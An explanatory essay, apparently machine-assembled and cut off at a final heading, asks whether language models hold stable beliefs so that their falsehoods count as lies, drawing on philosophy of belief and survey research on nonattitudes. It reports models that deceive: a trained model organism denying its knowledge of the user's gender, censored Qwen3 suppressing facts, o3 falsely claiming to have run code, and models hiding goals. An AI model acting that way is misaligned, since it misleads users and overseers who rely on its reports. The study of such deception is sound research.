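# Whether language models have stable beliefs that make lying well defined

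## What does a lie require of the speaker?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from vast amounts of text, and some of what they write is false. Researchers call some of these falsehoods lies and build detectors to catch them. Lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false, so a model can lie only if it has beliefs that are stable enough for a statement to contradict.

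Suppose that developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, and it does. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that this answer could have several explanations. The model may still believe that the sky is blue and say otherwise. It may have come to believe, sincerely, that the sky is green. Or it may have no belief behind the answer, only a trained reflex to say "green" whenever the sky comes up, with no internal sense that the claim is false. The answer would read the same in every case, but the model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue.

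The same puzzle arises in ordinary models, where nobody created it on purpose. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor political topics. One model, Qwen3, usually answers questions about the Uyghurs with falsehoods, such as that the Chinese government has always protected Uyghur traditions, but occasionally answers truthfully. Casademunt and colleagues take the occasional true answers as a sign that the model knows the facts and suppresses them. That reading is reasonable, but the mixture would also fit a model that learned both accounts from its training text without forming a stable belief in either.

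### The parts of the definition

Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of lying. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) starts from the most widely accepted one, that to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. Philosophers have challenged each of the definition's four conditions, which are a statement, a belief that it is false, an addressee and an intention to deceive.

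A statement requires language or some other conventional sign, such as a nod. Someone who wears a wig, fakes a limp or leaves something out may deceive people without lying to them. The censored models often refuse to answer a question or change the subject. A bare refusal is not a lie on this definition, though a false excuse for refusing could be.

On the traditional definition, a liar must believe that what he says is false, but it need not actually be false. Mahon's example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes that Gris is with his cousins and wants to send the guards to the wrong place. But Gris is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta has lied on this definition, even though his statement was true.

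In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models. They study knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. Let *C* be the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it answers, and let *r* be its final reply to the user. The reply *r* contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement *s* for which Bel(¬*s* | *C*) holds, meaning that the model believes *s* is false given the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true, as Ibbieta's was. Cooney and colleagues instead define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so Ibbieta's statement would not count as a lie. The difference hardly matters for tests built on familiar facts, because a capable model's beliefs about them will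 usually be true.

The addressee condition causes less trouble, since a chatbot's reply normally goes to a user, but it raises the question of what counts as speaking. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Hollinsworth and colleagues treat that reasoning as part of the context. Under their definition, a model that states a falsehood in its reasoning and then answers truthfully has not told a knowing falsehood.

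Philosophers disagree most sharply about intent. A witness in a violent criminal's trial might give untruthful testimony to avoid being killed, without intending anyone to believe it. What Mahon calls Deceptionists hold that a lie requires an intention to deceive, which makes it hard to say that the witness lied, although some of them broaden the notion of deceiving to include this case. Non-Deceptionists hold that the witness plainly lied.

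Most machine-learning work follows the Non-Deceptionists, largely for practical reasons. Hollinsworth and colleagues study knowing falsehoods to avoid the philosophical uncertainty about intent. Cooney and colleagues also leave intent out, while acknowledging that everyday usage typically includes it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps intent in its definition but writes it into the test scenarios instead of checking for it in the model. Researchers using these approaches don't have to establish what a model intends, but they all still have to establish what it believes.

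### Misleading truths, mistakes, guesses and stories

People can deceive each other without saying anything they disbelieve. In another of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, and most do not count it as a lie. A detector of knowing falsehoods would miss it. To cover such cases, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest interrogating the model afterwards and running the detector on those answers. Mary, for example, would have to confess, dodge or lie if John asked her outright whether she went out with Valentino last night.

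An honest mistake is the reverse case, in which the statement is false but the speaker believes it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a man whose paranoia makes him falsely believe that somebody has paid a bribe. What he says about the bribe is untruthful but honest, because he believes it. A model can also say something false without lying because its training data is out of date. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. With no access to the web or to today's date, it names France, the winners in 2018, as the reigning champions.

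Hallucinations, the usual term for a model's plausible and confident falsehoods, are harder to classify. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. It is hard to say which of the three dates, if any, the model believed.

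Kalai and colleagues explain such answers as guesses that training and testing encourage. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that a model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise equal model that admits when it doesn't know.

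Several ways of formalising lies have no room for this case. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), which builds a logical model of honest and dishonest speech, treats whatever the speaker's beliefs do not support as false, and so cannot represent a speaker who believes neither a claim nor its negation. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) rightly complains that people conflate lying with hallucination. It then defines the probability of hallucination on simple factual questions as one minus the probability of a true answer, which puts the invented birthday and the outdated World Cup champion in the same box. They differ in just the respect that matters for lying, since there is something like a belief behind the answer about France and apparently none behind the dates. (Some philosophers would add that anyone who flatly asserts what they have no opinion on is lying too.)

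Novelists and actors write or say sentences they know to be false, and on the traditional definition these are not lies only because the audience is not intended to believe them. A definition that drops this intent therefore needs another way to exclude fiction, and the usual one is to require assertion. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, two of the philosophers in Mahon's survey, hold that a speaker asserts something only when the speaker believes the conditions justify the hearer in thinking that the speaker accepts it. Fiction does not meet this requirement. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise require that a lie be asserted.

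It is often unclear whether models meet that requirement. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini assured him that it was, and included stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. The test would score this as dishonest because the reply contradicts a fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation, and compare it to an actor or an author. The stage directions support their doubt, because someone trying to fool the President would leave them out.

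### How a model comes to say anything

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

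Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" need not have picked one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the human gives up, it names something that fits them all. Ask it to generate that last reply again and it will sometimes name a different object. (A model that first writes down an object in hidden reasoning would avoid this, as Shanahan and colleagues point out.)

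They propose using such repetition to distinguish kinds of falsehood. A model that is making things up should give widely varying answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthdays, while a model with wrong information should repeat the same mistake. A deceptive model might also be consistent, but its answers would tend to change between contexts, because a good deceiver adapts the story to what each listener knows. The idea is useful, but varying answers may not mean that a model is making things up. Qwen3's answers about the Uyghurs also vary, and Casademunt and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the model imperfectly suppresses.

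The probabilities depend on the whole context, which includes the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and usually a system prompt. The system prompt contains instructions from the developer or operator that the user may never see, and one sentence in it can change the model's answer to a question asked much later in the conversation. The formula for a knowing falsehood therefore includes the context, *C*, so that it refers to what the model believes in the context where it speaks. A contrary answer given in another context is at best indirect evidence of that belief.

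Developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant through a second stage of training, post-training, which according to *The Assistant Axis* (2026) may combine example conversations, feedback from human raters and training against a written specification. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a character. In their account, the first stage teaches the model to simulate many kinds of people and fictional figures, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They use this to explain some odd falsehoods, such as the claim OpenAI's o3 has sometimes made to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The model has no MacBook, but because it draws on human characters to play its part, it may well produce a human programmer's excuse. If the account is right, anyone who accuses a model of lying also has to specify whether the statement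 contradicts the character's belief or the underlying model's. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has any beliefs of its own.

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label such as "true" or "false" from these numbers. They can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. This is often informative, but Smith and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect what drives the answer, and that deception may leave no trace in it. To test their methods, researchers also make model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known trait, such as a secret that the model denies.

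Cooney and colleagues trained one such organism to believe that its user is a woman and to hide that belief. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly whether it thought the user was male or female, it noted in its reasoning that it knew the answer and should deny it, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender. This is about as clear as a model's lie gets, though the reply would look like ordinary tact without the reasoning and the translation.

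Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them has the goal, so only that one is lying. Without the reasoning, the two transcripts have the same structure, and a reader can't tell from the replies which model is lying.

Accuracy is easier to test than honesty because the tester has access to the facts. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so a model that knows more appears more honest. Testing honesty requires knowing what the speaker believes, and the obvious way to find out, asking the speaker, works only if the speaker answers honestly.

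## What would it mean for a language model to believe something?

For most purposes, a belief can be roughly defined as a state that leads a model to treat a proposition as true across the questions, inferences and actions it bears on. A model that believes the sky is blue should say so when asked, treat a photograph of a green sky as probably fake, and choose blue for the sky when it writes a program that draws a landscape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes several more exact accounts, which differ on whether a model whose answers keep changing has a belief.

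### Beliefs as predictions

For Daniel Dennett, a system believes whatever we have to attribute to it, along with suitable desires, to predict its behaviour simply and fairly accurately. Having a belief requires nothing more, so the system's inner workings don't matter. Philosophers call this view interpretationism. We don't need to attribute beliefs to predict everything a person's body does. Physics is enough to predict a diver's path through the air, and a little knowledge of what hearts are for is enough to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. But neither helps much with Heddy, who is boarding up her windows, stocking up on provisions and making phone calls. Her behaviour makes sense if she believes that a hurricane may be coming.

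People already treat chatbots this way. Smith and colleagues, who adopt a version of the view, imagine a programmer complaining that Gemini "thinks" he is using one piece of software when he is using another. The programmer can then usefully predict that naming the right software in the prompt will solve the problem. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes the related argument that models can coin a new name for something and use it to refer to that thing, and that beliefs and intentions explain this more easily than the details of the model's inner workings do.

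A belief predicts behaviour only when combined with a desire. Heddy would leave her windows alone if she wanted the storm to wreck the house. Smith and colleagues point out that with animals we can usually guess the desires (food, safety, mates) and work out the beliefs from what the animal does. With language models we are unsure of both. For example, the model that developers trained to say that the sky is green might believe the sky is blue and want to say otherwise, or it might believe the sky is green and want to tell the truth. Both interpretations predict the same answer to a question about the sky's colour.

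Further questions about sunsets or paint might distinguish between the two interpretations. But Dennett accepts that incompatible interpretations will sometimes fit all the evidence equally well, and that there is then no fact about which is correct. This is often harmless, as when someone who says he left his keycard at home has no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. If "believes it is blue" and "believes it is green" fit equally well, though, there is no fact about whether the model lied.

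Unstable answers are a worse problem for this account. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change of wording makes a model behave very differently, no single set of beliefs and goals will predict what it does. They sketch two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess today is unrelated to the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varying answers, and the model often says things it doesn't believe.

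According to the second reply, unstable answers are evidence of lying rather than of a lack of belief. That may be true of some models, but the variation can't establish it. Anyone who calls the shifting answers lies still has to identify the belief they contradict.

### Beliefs as bundles of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel also puts little weight on internal mechanisms, but he defines belief by the believer's dispositions rather than by what helps an observer predict behaviour. In *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), he holds that to believe something is to be disposed, other things being equal, to act and react as a typical believer of it would. Someone who believes the local shop closes on Sundays will tend to say so, conclude that she must buy milk on Saturday, and feel surprised if she sees customers inside on a Sunday.

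None of these dispositions is essential to belief. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong would probably not have said so, but he would have said it silently to himself and felt disapproval. The account therefore allows for liars, who have most of a believer's dispositions but not the disposition to say what they believe.

A dispositional account of belief also allows for people who have only some of the relevant dispositions. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not. He thinks it isn't quite right to say that such a person believes in equality, or to say that they don't. He calls this an in-between state of belief, a term he introduced in *In-Between Believing* (2001).

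Many models may be in between believing and not believing many things. Qwen3, which usually gives false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gives true ones, has some of the dispositions of a model that knows the facts and some of a model that doesn't. If it is in between, there may be no plain yes or no to whether its false answers are lies. Schwitzgebel once judged that chatbots from the time of Bard, Google's predecessor to Gemini, did not believe things. His reasons, quoted on Downes's blog, included that they changed their answers and had no stable "opinion".

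Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* gives conscious experience a central role. If models feel nothing, they can't feel surprise, so they lack some of the dispositions that make up a belief, however consistent they are. This need not rule models out, because the account requires only a good enough match with the typical believer.

Other philosophers reject the approach altogether. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's attempts to improve on older dispositional theories fail. Schwitzgebel himself concedes that if believing something just is being disposed to behave in certain ways, it isn't clear that beliefs can cause behaviour, as we normally think they do.

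### Beliefs as internal states

Most philosophers of mind accept some version of the view that a believer has an internal representation of what she believes. When Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, he stores this fact and may not think of it for days. When he later watches a video about molluscs with his daughter, the stored fact causes him to tell her. On this representational account, a belief is a state with the right content (that garden snails are hermaphrodites) and the right role, which includes being available for reasoning and planning.

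Containing information is not enough for belief. A printed encyclopedia contains the information that Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't believe anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the same point about language models, which could represent a great deal without any of those representations being beliefs. On its account, beliefs are distinctive because they are mistaken if they are false, whereas a desire isn't mistaken just because it is never fulfilled.

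This account is the most compatible with unstable answers, because the internal state may stay the same while the answers change, as it does in a person who tells different lies to different people. It also gives researchers an internal state to look for. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the usual ways of eliciting human beliefs work badly on models. Economists, for example, pay people more for more accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

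Suppose researchers find a pattern in a model's activations that seems to mark sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that such a pattern must meet before it is useful to call it a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the mark is mostly right about things the model should know. A mark fails if it labels sentences like "Paris is in France" as true only half the time. The standard exists because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models do so well at their tasks. It applies only to settled and fairly easy questions, so a model can hold any view about free will or string theory and still pass. But an accurate mark may track something other than truth, because on most test sets the true sentences are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe.

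A mark that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true fails the test of coherence. Some early probes failed in this way when researchers added "not" to their test sentences. A mark also fails if it labels "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" differently, since these describe the same situation. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't treat both "it is even" and "it is not even" as true.

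Uniformity requires the same mark to work across subjects. A mark that works for comparisons between numbers but not for the locations of cities doesn't meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model with a different mark for every subject might still track the truth piecemeal, but it would have no single representation of truth, and researchers could not use what they learned about one subject to read its beliefs about another.

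To meet the standard of use, the mark must affect what the model does. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. The researcher then alters its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" carries the mark for false, and asks again. If the model now suggests the newspaper, it was probably using the mark. If it still recommends the umbrella, the mark may be a by-product of its computations that has no effect on its answer. The standard doesn't require the model to say what it believes, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs are as helpful to a deceiver as to a truth-teller.

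Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any current model meets all four standards, each of which is a matter of degree. They also don't say how long a belief must last. People's beliefs mostly persist from day to day and change when they learn something, but Herrmann and Levinstein think it is too early to require this of models, except perhaps within one conversation. This omission may matter less for lying than it seems, because a liar needs the relevant belief only at the moment of speaking. But evidence about the belief usually comes from some other moment.

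### The case against attributing beliefs to models

The best-known objection to saying that language models have beliefs is that they only predict text. Their training rewards plausible continuations, whether or not these are true, so critics call them "stochastic parrots" that reproduce patterns without understanding them. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that these critics confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favored humans for leaving descendants rather than for finding the truth, but keeping track of the truth helped them do so. It could also help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook.

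There is some evidence that learning to predict can lead a model to represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. Researchers could use probes on the model's activations to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, so the model had learned to keep track of the board. This answers the claim that predictors can't represent the world, but it doesn't prove that they have beliefs, because a representation need not be a belief.

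A second objection is that models have no contact with the things they talk about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to imitate one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands, so according to the objection it can't know what the message is about.

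Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus. But they point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes a model's activations, so a causal chain connects cats to the model, even if it is longer than the one through our eyes. The objection is also weaker against the many current models that process images and those that control robots.

Grace Helton argues that a genuine belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. This suggests another challenge, because a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, normally stay fixed after release. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do respond to evidence within a conversation. That change disappears when the conversation ends, but people also forget things.

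Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which models can't plausibly have. If they are right, models assert nothing, and so they can't lie whatever they believe, because a lie needs an assertion as well as a belief. Most people who ask a chatbot for train times would find it hard to accept that its answer asserts nothing.

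Smith and colleagues raise the objection that matters most for lie detection. We are surest that people are lying when their actions contradict their words, as when a man says the ice is safe but walks around the lake instead of crossing it. A chatbot that only talks can't be caught this way. If it says one thing and later the opposite, both are just statements, and nothing marks either one as what it really believes.

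Smith and colleagues suggest that models that take actions may offer better evidence. Coding agents, for example, write files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. If an agent reports that its program works and then spends an hour repairing it, the repair is good evidence that it didn't believe the report. Goldstein and Levinstein find such behaviour hard to dismiss, but they add that users set these agents' goals and that each session typically begins with no memory of the last. They consider it an open question whether agents have beliefs and desires in the full sense.

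### Quasi-beliefs

Researchers often want to know whether a model believes it is writing code for Linux or Windows without first settling what a mind is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief" for such cases. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can reasonably interpret its behaviour as that of something that has the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

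Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, use "belief" in much this way, for whatever helps explain and predict what a model does. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and defends attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to models under certain conditions. It argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to do so, and that these states need not involve anything as demanding as consciousness.

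*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) argues that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. For questions about lying, it matters more that even quasi-beliefs require consistency. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, but he accepts that they lack them on subjects where their answers are too inconsistent. On those subjects, there is no quasi-belief for a model's statement to contradict.

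### Whose belief is it?

People disagree about whether "the model" has beliefs partly because it is unclear what "the model" refers to. Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that, in the strict sense, the model is only the function that computes probabilities for the next token. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. Shanahan is willing to say that the function encodes knowledge, but he thinks it is misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. It becomes more appropriate to speak of belief as the surrounding system does more.

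"Role Play with Large Language Models," by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, treats a chatbot's words as those of a character. On this account, when a chatbot lies, it is the character who lies, and nothing behind the character has beliefs of its own. The comparison with acting is therefore imperfect, because an actor who plays Iago has his own beliefs.

Critics disagree about whether the character has beliefs. Jonathan Birch thinks it does not, because several copies of a model, on different machines, may produce the replies in one conversation. He concludes that the character is a projection in the user's mind. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that characters plausibly have minds and beliefs that continue through a conversation.

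Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or any machine, and he looks for beliefs in that entity. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart. Different computers around the world may store the cart at different times, but it is still one cart, and the customer can rely on finding the same items in it.

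The role-play account would also be challenged if researchers found a state in the trained network that met Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief whichever character was speaking. It would then be hard to maintain that the network has no beliefs of its own. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a character draws on part of a larger set of beliefs, so both the character and the network could have beliefs.

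They also gave Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about the world before and after its post-training. The post-trained assistant rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive than the original network did. This could mean that the assistant character has a more negative view of the world than the network that produces it. But post-training changes the network too, so the result doesn't show that two sets of beliefs exist at the same time.

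Whether a statement is a lie can depend on whose beliefs we consider. Gemini, playing a secret service agent who knew about the incident, assured the President that the documents were secure. The agent lied, but if the assistant took the prompt as a writing exercise, it only wrote a scene in which a character lies.

A character can also be sincere while the network playing it says something it represents as false. Suppose a museum uses a system prompt that visitors can't see to make a chatbot play a fourteenth-century physician. A child asks what causes plague, and the chatbot answers that it is corrupted air. If the physician is the speaker, he has made an honest mistake, because he believes this. If the network is the speaker, and it represents that bacteria cause plague, it has knowingly said something false. The child gets the same wrong answer in either case, and the physician's sincerity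 would not reassure the child's parents.

Other statements can only contradict a belief held within the conversation. Suppose a user tells a model that a meeting is on Thursday, and the model later tells a colleague in the same chat that it is on Tuesday. The network learned nothing about this meeting in training, so the weights contain no belief for the statement to contradict. For most accusations of lying, the natural candidate for the believer is the model in one conversation, because that is where the statement occurs. This choice also fits Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the model believes given its context. On this view, however, a tester who opens a new chat to find out what "the model" believes is questioning a different believer from the one that made the statement.

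Every account requires a believer to be stable in some way, but the accounts differ on what must be stable. For an interpretationist, the model's behaviour must be regular enough across situations that we can predict it by attributing a belief. Schwitzgebel requires that what the model says, infers and does mostly fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein require an internal state that survives rewording, works across subjects and keeps guiding the output, even if the model's statements vary. If the believer exists only within a conversation, its beliefs need to last only that long, so a model that gives opposite answers in two conversations may have had a stable belief in each. Giving the same answer every time may not amount to belief if nothing else the model does depends on that answer.

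## What do surveys show about people who answer without an opinion?

The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked them the same political questions each time. The questions were about current disputes, such as whether the federal government should help towns pay for new schools and whether it should leave electric power and housing to private business. The political scientist Philip Converse found in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that, on a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

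Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion. They answered anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and made up another answer when asked again two years later. Survey researchers call such answers nonattitudes. Someone who gives them can contradict herself without lying, because she never believed either answer was false.

### Firm opinions and coin tosses

Respondents' answers didn't drift further from the originals in four years than in two, as they should have if people were gradually changing their minds. Researchers measure the stability of answers, known as test-retest reliability, with a correlation, which is 1 if the answers in one year perfectly predict those in another and 0 if they are no help at all. On the policy questions it was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 over two years, and Robert Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*,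 notes that it was almost the same over four. The national totals also barely moved, as Tom Smith (1981) points out in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, so changes of mind in one direction would have had to cancel out those in the other almost exactly.

Converse proposed what he called a "black and white" model, in which some people have opinions on an issue that never change and everyone else answers at random. He could test this because, under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. Those who did not switch are a mixture of people with firm opinions and people who happened to choose the same side twice, so their 1958 answers should predict their 1960 answers fairly well, but not perfectly.

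Converse tested his model on the question about power and housing, which had the least stable answers. The correlation between the 1956 and 1958 answers was 0.24. If the model was right, the correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers should have been 0 among the people who had switched and 0.47 among the rest. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. Converse estimated that less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on this issue. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he supposed that a small number of people had genuinely changed their minds about those.

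Converse thought the questions worked well enough for people who cared about the subject, so he did not blame them for the unstable answers. Respondents who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on that issue, almost as stable as people's loyalty to a political party. He also estimated that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would take the same position twice. Smith considers this estimate weaker evidence because Converse inferred it from other data and never interviewed the politicians repeatedly.

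### Real opinions, badly measured

Critics replied that most respondents did have opinions and that the survey measured them badly. John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued in 1974 that people's underlying attitudes were stable, but that their answers varied around those attitudes because of passing influences and the difficulty of fitting their views into the available options. Smith accepts the distinction between an attitude and an answer, but he objects that Pierce and Rose assumed the stability they needed to show. Anyone who assumes that a stable attitude lies behind the answers will interpret every change as error, however often the answers change.

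In 1975, Christopher Achen reasoned that if vague questions cause the instability, everyone's answers should be unstable, including those of people who follow politics closely. If a lack of opinions causes it, the instability should be concentrated among people who pay little attention. He found that political sophistication made almost no difference and concluded that "measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents."

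Erikson also rejected a literal reading of the black-and-white model. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated the average correlation between people's true attitudes at the beginning and end of the four years to be 0.84, far higher than the correlation between their answers. He allowed for a milder version of Converse's view, in which people give steadier answers about the issues that interest them most.

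It is surprisingly hard to tell the two explanations apart. Imagine a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided. Suppose first that Converse is right, that 40% of people have firm opinions, and that the other 60% toss a coin in every interview. Everyone with a firm opinion gives the same answer twice, and so do half of the coin-tossers, so the proportion who agree with themselves is

0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7.

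Suppose instead that everyone has a firm opinion, but the question is so confusing that each person reports it correctly only with probability *p*. Two answers from the same person match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This also equals 0.7 if *p* is about 0.816. A researcher who interviewed each person twice could not tell whether 60% of the population had no opinion or everyone had a firm one.

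A third interview doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, 55% of people give the same answer all three times. Those who switched between the first two interviews are equally likely to say yes or no in the third, and 79% of those who didn't switch repeat their answer. Converse's test relied on comparing switchers with non-switchers over three interviews, so a population with real but badly reported opinions would pass it too, at least where opinion is evenly divided.

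Interviewing the same people ten times would distinguish between two possible populations. If 40% of people have firm opinions and the rest choose between two answers by coin toss, about 40% will give the same answer all ten times, because coin tosses almost never produce ten identical answers. If everyone has an opinion and reports it correctly with probability 0.816, only about 13% will give the same answer every time (0.816 to the tenth power), and most will give one answer eight or nine times. About 15% of the first population would split five to five, compared with 2% of the second.

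Asking the same question many times is hardly practical with people, who remember what they said last time and lose patience. It is much easier with a language model, which can answer the question in hundreds of separate conversations.

### Mixed feelings

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman published a third explanation in 1992. In their model, most people don't have a fixed opinion on each political issue. They have considerations for and against, and they answer based on whichever come to mind.

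In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller gives the example of someone who wants public services but hates paying for them. If an interviewer asks him about government services around the tax filing deadline, he may say the government should cut them. A few months later, just after a news report about teachers losing their jobs, he may say the opposite. Both answers express something he thinks, and he has neither misunderstood the question nor invented an answer to please the interviewer.

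Suppose seven of a woman's ten considerations favour more services, and she answers according to whichever comes to mind first. She will say "more" 70% of the time, and two of her answers will match with a probability of 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²), even if her considerations stay the same. She is a good candidate for what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between state of belief.

Many people change their answers even to a real question about government services. Interviewers asked the same Americans in 1990 and 1992 to choose a position on a scale from 1 (many fewer services) to 7 (many more). Only 22% chose the same number both times. Another 32% moved a little but stayed on the same side or near the middle, while 17% moved substantially. Most of the rest gave an opinion in one interview but not in the other. Even among people who took the most extreme position against services in 1990, a fifth favoured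 more services in 1992.

Better-informed people gave steadier answers to this question. Zaller reports that later studies, with richer data than Achen's, have usually found the same pattern, although political information explains only part of the instability. He concludes that hard questions and weakly developed attitudes both contribute to it. In his model, people who follow politics tend to accept arguments from their own side and reject the others, so they draw on more consistent considerations and give steadier answers.

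Even ten repetitions could not always distinguish people who are torn from people who have no opinion. Someone with five considerations on each side will answer at random, and so will someone who has never thought about the matter. Converse anticipated this problem in a footnote and suggested a way to tell the two apart. If the researcher rewords the statement so that it is slightly easier to agree with, a person who is evenly torn should agree more often, while someone with no opinion should keep answering at random because the change means nothing to him. Converse didn't run this test, but he thought it absurd to think that the question about power and housing had left most of the country in "perfect and exquisite conflict".

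Erikson goes further and calls the word "nonattitude" technically a misnomer, because a respondent who answers at random still has some probability of saying yes, which we could call her true position. On the question about power and housing, he calculated that people without opinions had a 0.586 probability of giving the favourable answer. The probability makes sense as a statistic, but calling it a "position" stretches the word. She may lean slightly towards yes only because she likes to be agreeable, and that leaning gives her no belief about electric power that a statement could contradict.

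### Opinions about laws that don't exist

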